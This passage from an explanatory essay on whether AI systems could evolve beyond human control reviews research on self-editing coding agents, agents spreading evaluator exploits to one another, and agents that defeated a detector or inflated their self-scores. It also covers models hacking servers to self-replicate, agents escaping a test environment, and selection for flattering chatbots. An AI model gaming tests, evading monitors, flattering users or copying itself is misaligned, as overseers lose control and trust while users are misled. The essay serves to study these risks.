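Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent saw only passing solutions from the agent before it, and the original source took part only in the first step. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally displaced the exploits. On problems that the target usually failed, however, the exploits persisted in several chains and became more common in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents.

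Their mathematical model explains why difficulty matters. Let x be the share of exploits among the passing solutions, and suppose it is small. An agent that sees k examples then has a chance of about kx of seeing one exploit. If it copies that exploit with probability θ, it produces exploits at a rate of kxθ. Meanwhile, it solves problems honestly at a rate of about u. The share of exploits in the next step is therefore about x multiplied by

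R = kθ / u

With five examples and the chance of copying fixed at 10 per cent, R depends on the share of problems the agent solves honestly. If it solves 80 per cent, R is 0.625 and the exploit dies out. If it solves only 25 per cent, R is 2 and the exploit's share doubles at each step while the exploit is rare.

In the Gemini chains, the comments that justified the exploit also became more frequent and more persuasive. The sixth agent in one of these chains was a far more effective source than the original. Ten examples from it raised Qwen3 235B's rate from 15.6 to 87.1 per cent. Selection may be part of the reason, since an exploit with a convincing comment is more likely to be copied. Gemini may also add to whatever explanation it reads, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

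These exploits do not change the target model. Their influence ends when the examples are removed, unless an agent has saved the exploit in memory or in its own code. A system whose agents share experience and also edit themselves could save it in both places. In DGM an exploit passes only from parent to child, so deleting one branch of the archive would remove it.

### Fixed models, sandboxes and readable edits

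There is a fairly strong case that self-editing agents are manageable at DGM's scale. The model never changes, so everything that evolves is in a folder that people can read, compare with earlier versions and delete. A run produces about 80 edits, which one person could read in a working week at half an hour each, and a week's pay is small compared with the cost of the run. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), another successor, also runs its agents in containers without network access and lets them read the host computer's files but not change them.

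Review also works when it is independent of the agent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which agents kept giving their own work near-perfect scores while their results on sealed tests were low or getting worse. An outside check that accepted or rejected each change improved results across six models. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a separate model that reviewed each solution blocked most exploits. It did worse when it could see that the solution had passed the weak evaluator, and the strictest reviewers rejected some honest solutions.

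However, these protections only help if somebody uses them. *Mendel Gödel Machine* adds no dedicated safety audit of its evolved agents, and it warns against using them outside the sandbox without a new review. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't affect which agents score well. For example, the agent that defeated DGM's detector was running in a sandbox.

The model is also fixed only during the search and can be replaced afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their best SWE-bench agent without changing its code, its score rose from 50.0 to 59.5 per cent. The starting agent scored 19.0 per cent with the same new model, slightly less than with the original one. The effect of evolved code therefore depends on the model used with it, so a reviewer who has approved an agent with one model would need to test it again with the next.

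## The dispute over AI that evolves without a breeder

The self-editing agents wrote their own changes, but people chose the benchmark, kept the archive and paid for the computers. In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Viktor Müller and colleagues warn that AI systems may soon evolve in an ecosystem, where nobody decides which ones reproduce. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist.

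The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal in July 2026 with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that such evolution would be dangerous but thinks today's AI is much further from it than Müller and colleagues suggest.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Three years earlier, Hendrycks had argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would produce selfish AI. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are close to Dennett's. One condition is that later systems resemble earlier ones, but this does not require direct copying. A model trained from scratch also meets the condition if it reuses an older model's architecture and data.

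Hendrycks expects competition between companies, and between armed forces, to weaken safety measures until selection favours selfish systems. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it.

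This example shows how competition could spread harmful behaviour. But the behaviour spreads because it makes money for a company, and large enough fines would remove that advantage. It does not show that the agent would also come to protect itself against its owner.

According to the more common argument about dangerous AI, "instrumental convergence", a sufficiently intelligent system will protect itself because it cannot achieve its goals once someone switches it off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of an essay by Boudry, points out that this argument rests on contested assumptions about intelligence and motivation. The evolutionary argument doesn't depend on those assumptions, since the parasites in Tierra spread without having any goals.

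### Why selection could weaken human control

Müller and colleagues begin with the parts of AI systems that people and programs can already copy, vary and select. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises their examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt evolve the instructions given to a language model, and AutoML-Zero evolved short learning programs from basic mathematical operations. People also share adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, and merge the weights of several models into one. Most of this is still breeding, because developers choose the tests used to select variants.

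Breeding AI could still weaken the breeder's control. A cow bred to give more milk is no better at escaping from the farm, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues argue that people rely on being better at it to stay in control.

In an ecosystem, taking resources from others will spread if it leaves more surviving copies, so Müller and colleagues call selfish behaviour the default there. Hamilton's rule partly supports this. AI systems share no genome with people, so relatedness is zero, and selection does not favour helping people when doing so leaves a system with fewer copies. But help that also benefits the system can still spread. As long as people supply the computers, a system they find useful will get more computers to run on.

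A system does not have to be intelligent to do harm. The rabies virus has only five genes, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms by releasing oxygen. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots with only an animal's intelligence could also do serious harm, especially if many of them worked together.

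The rabies example is limited because the virus evolved its ability to manipulate mammals over a long time in them, and a new digital replicator would not have that history. However, a language model has already learned a great deal about people from their writing before any such evolution begins.

AI could also change faster than organisms do. Animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes, but an AI system can save what it has learned and copy it to its successors. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another shortcut, similar to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might work out what function it needs to survive, then find suitable code and add it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

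### When a control selects for evasion

Müller and colleagues compare attempts to contain evolving AI with the use of antibiotics. They argue that any control that is not completely effective will favour the variants that get round it.

Suppose each escaped agent runs for a week and starts three copies, and a security tool deletes 90 per cent of the copies. An ordinary agent then leaves 0.3 surviving copies on average. A rare evasive variant loses only 60 per cent of its copies, so it leaves 1.2. A population that starts with a million ordinary agents and one evasive agent will have about six of each after ten weeks. After twenty weeks, the ordinary agents will be gone and about 38 evasive ones will remain. Without the tool, both kinds would leave three copies, and the evasive variant would remain one in a million.

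The argument is right about the direction of selection, but an imperfect control can still succeed. If the tool deleted 70 per cent of the evasive agents' copies, each agent would leave an average of only 0.9 surviving copies, and the evasive agents would die out too. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. Acting early also helps, because a small population produces fewer variants that might evade the control.

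Müller and colleagues think AI could begin a "major transition" in evolution, as when single cells gave rise to organisms with many cells. They qualify this warning by noting that AI systems still depend on people for maintenance and that their self-improvement takes place within sandboxes. They also consider catastrophe less likely when AI evolves under breeders than when it evolves in an ecosystem.

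### Proposals to control reproduction

Their main proposal is that people should keep central control over AI reproduction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says this control must be "absolute and complete". The Flemish academy likewise calls for strict and complete human control over agents that copy themselves in its press release (KVAB, 2026).

Müller and colleagues want a person to approve any action by which a system deploys or hosts itself. They want developers to record where adapters and merged models came from, and reviewers to check them before reuse. They also want routine tests for deception, licences for developers, staged releases, outside audits and ways to override a running system.

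In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose more specific rules. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and model merges. No agent would be allowed to acquire cloud computing by itself, and every variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke. They ask for measurable thresholds but give no numbers, such as how many unsupervised copies should trigger a response.

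Central control is hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. No authority can approve every copy of a file that is already on thousands of private machines. Governments could require cloud companies to identify an owner for every agent they host, but the rule would not cover agents on private hardware.

### Boudry's comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). Using a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees. The more that intelligent agents direct variation and selection, the less the process resembles evolution in the wild. They call the directed kind domestication, and argue that people can use it to select for obedience and against aggression.

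An article on Human Progress defines domestication as human control over reproduction. People usually kill dogs that attack humans, or at least don't breed from them, so most dogs are not aggressive towards people. Pit bulls and rottweilers are partial exceptions, because some breeders wanted aggression towards other animals. House cats are only partly domesticated. Feral animals are those that have escaped human control.

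Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, applies this to AI. Companies, regulators and customers favour obedient, helpful systems, so systems that lack these qualities get fewer successors. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves through selection on benchmarks that people set. Boudry also denies that selecting for ability makes systems harder to control. After decades of selection, chess programs play far better than any human and are as easy to control as ever.

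Chess programs show that greater ability does not always reduce control, but they are weak evidence about systems that can also act on their surroundings, such as coding agents that change files and run commands. Chess programs can only choose moves, so they have had no opportunity to resist control, whatever their ability.

Müller and colleagues object that no central breeder exists. Even if a company selects for obedience, other people can copy and modify an open-weight model and select for something else, such as the ability to attract attention or get past filters. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had countless breeders, who produced many kinds of dog because they wanted different things. He expects similar variety in AI. His answer is reasonable for traits on which people disagree. But users who want different things may all prefer an agent that keeps working when it meets an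 obstacle, and some of those obstacles may be safety measures.

This comparison also oversimplifies the history of domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) write in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose through more kinds of interaction than human control alone. They add that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. Calling an AI system domesticated therefore doesn't settle whether people control its reproduction.

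### What Boudry thinks is missing

Boudry says that truly Darwinian AI would have to reproduce without human supervision and compete over many generations. For deception to evolve, deceptive systems would have to pass on the trait and outcompete honest ones. He argues that the opposite happens at present, because companies retrain models when they find deceptive behaviour.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also doubts that selection has a suitable individual to act on. He cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that developers select weights, architectures and training procedures, and that one AI service may start dozens of models for brief tasks. Unlike a moth with deceptive wing markings, such a service has no single body whose survival depends on deception.

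However, Boudry's position is conditional. He finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce in the wild, through an accident or a malicious release, and would be very hard to eradicate. He supports a ban on releasing agents that replicate themselves. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to find feral AI. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Parasites can still kill millions, so this is stronger evidence against human extinction than against a serious disaster.

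### The authors' rejoinder

Müller and colleagues replied that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should plan for the worst case that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power, for example, for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he is open to a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they disagree less about policy than about how soon the danger might arrive.

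They also disagree about whether testing behaviour is enough. Boudry answers the objection that such tests can miss rare failures by saying that animal breeders worked this way for millennia without understanding genetics. But dog breeders could watch an animal for years in most of the situations it would meet, whereas a general-purpose AI agent can meet far more situations than its developers can test.

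Müller and colleagues argue that deception need not have evolved to be dangerous. A model that learned deception in training could gain influence over people and use it to get the means to replicate. Boudry replies that models only imitate deceptive people and have no interests to serve. Even if he is right, a lie can persuade an administrator to hand over a password just as well when the model has nothing to gain.

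### A model that people copy because they like it

Suppose a company tests many variants of a chatbot on its users and makes more copies of those with the best ratings. At first, 10 per cent of the copies flatter their users. If each flattering copy leaves 1.2 times as many copies in the next round as each of the others, the flattering share rises to 41 per cent after ten rounds and 81 per cent after twenty.

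The company set the fitness function when it chose user ratings as the score. Nobody asked for flattery, but Hendrycks notes that a system can spread by appearing useful without being useful, and flattery is one way to do that. Although flattery is a fitness exploit, the company is still a breeder because it can change the score, test for flattery or withdraw the model. Boudry compares this sort of harm to addictive cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed for profit.

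If the company publishes the weights, thousands of people may modify the model and share the results, and no one then sets the score for the whole population. Müller and colleagues would call this ecology, while Boudry would call it breeding by many people. Both descriptions are partly right. Nobody can withdraw every copy, but each copy still exists because somebody wanted it, and a variant that everyone disliked would disappear.

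If the company withdraws a popular chatbot and users who have grown attached to it protest until it is brought back, flattery has helped the chatbot survive its breeder's decision, although the chatbot planned nothing. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar. Boudry thinks it adds nothing to say that such a plant manipulates us, because the breeders' wishes already explain the result. With a chatbot, those wishes may be harder to treat as fixed, because its conversations can change what users want, and so change the fitness function that scores it.

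The chatbot could spread regardless of what people wanted only if it could pay for computers and start its own copies. Researchers have begun to measure this ability, which an ecosystem in the full sense would require.

### How well models can replicate

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a language model there. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The table excludes attempts that the model refused.

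| Model | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The improvement within a year is large, but success rates also depend on how often a model refuses. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 attempts, so it succeeded in only 15 per cent of them. The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight Qwen model because they cannot transfer their own weights. Only the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves.

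Some copies made further copies. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 per cent in the first step to 9 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third, though each step used different targets. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

The targets were easy because each server had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the researchers gave the agent its address. An agent on the open internet would have to find vulnerable servers with enough storage and suitable graphics processors, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. A population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before someone shuts it down. At a success rate of 6 per cent, that takes about 17 attempts per copy, even on targets this easy.

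Speed would be less of an obstacle. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a thousand generations could pass in three to six weeks if every copy started the next immediately. A million would take 57 to 114 years. Boudry writes in one essay that a drive for self-preservation could arise from thousands of generations of blind selection, and in the other he refers to millions of rounds. People would have far less warning if thousands were enough.

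Müller and colleagues' rejoinder cites this study as evidence of "unauthorized self-copying", but the researchers' prompt told the agents to copy themselves. The study measured their ability to do so and did not test whether they would try without instructions. Air and colleagues report that success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts. They also cite an experiment in which over half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computing cluster. The tendency therefore seems to depend strongly on the situation.

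Readers of Boudry's second essay raised a more recent case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader called this functional self-preservation and replication. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The incident is strong evidence that agents can escape from a test environment, but much weaker evidence that they are evolving, because evolution also needs inherited differences that affect how many copies survive.

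### Observations that would support each side

Rana and Singh list the properties that would together make an agent system able to evolve: heredity, variation, selection, the ability to start new copies of itself, and access to outside computers or services. Air and colleagues' agents could copy themselves and reach other machines, but their weights stayed the same. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents inherit changes and undergo selection, but people run the copying procedure and keep the agents in sandboxes.

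Finding a system with all these properties outside human supervision would strongly support Müller and colleagues' argument. Investigators might find agents on machines whose owners had never agreed to run them, with later copies carrying changes that helped them survive. A rise in the share of evasive copies after each attempt to remove them would match the comparison with antibiotics. Their argument about breeding would also gain support if successive models became harder to control as they became more capable, despite sustained efforts to select for obedience.

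Boudry's view would gain support if models became much more capable and remained easy to correct, including open-weight models that many people had modified. It would also gain support if escaped agents soon stopped running when nobody maintained them or paid for their computers. No feral population is known today, which supports him on timing but doesn't refute a warning about the future.

Boudry cites reports of improving scores on safety tests as a sign that domestication is working. But Ofria's organisms passed his test while copying themselves faster outside it, so researchers would also need evidence from ordinary use.

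Researchers could test part of the dispute by starting two populations of agents from the same obedient model on an isolated network. People would choose which agents reproduced in one population, while agents in the other would compete for computing time. If the second population stayed obedient for thousands of generations, domestication would be more durable than Müller and colleagues fear. If its agents soon began to hide copies or resist shutdown, and those in the first did not, the result would support both Boudry's distinction and the warning about losing control of reproduction.
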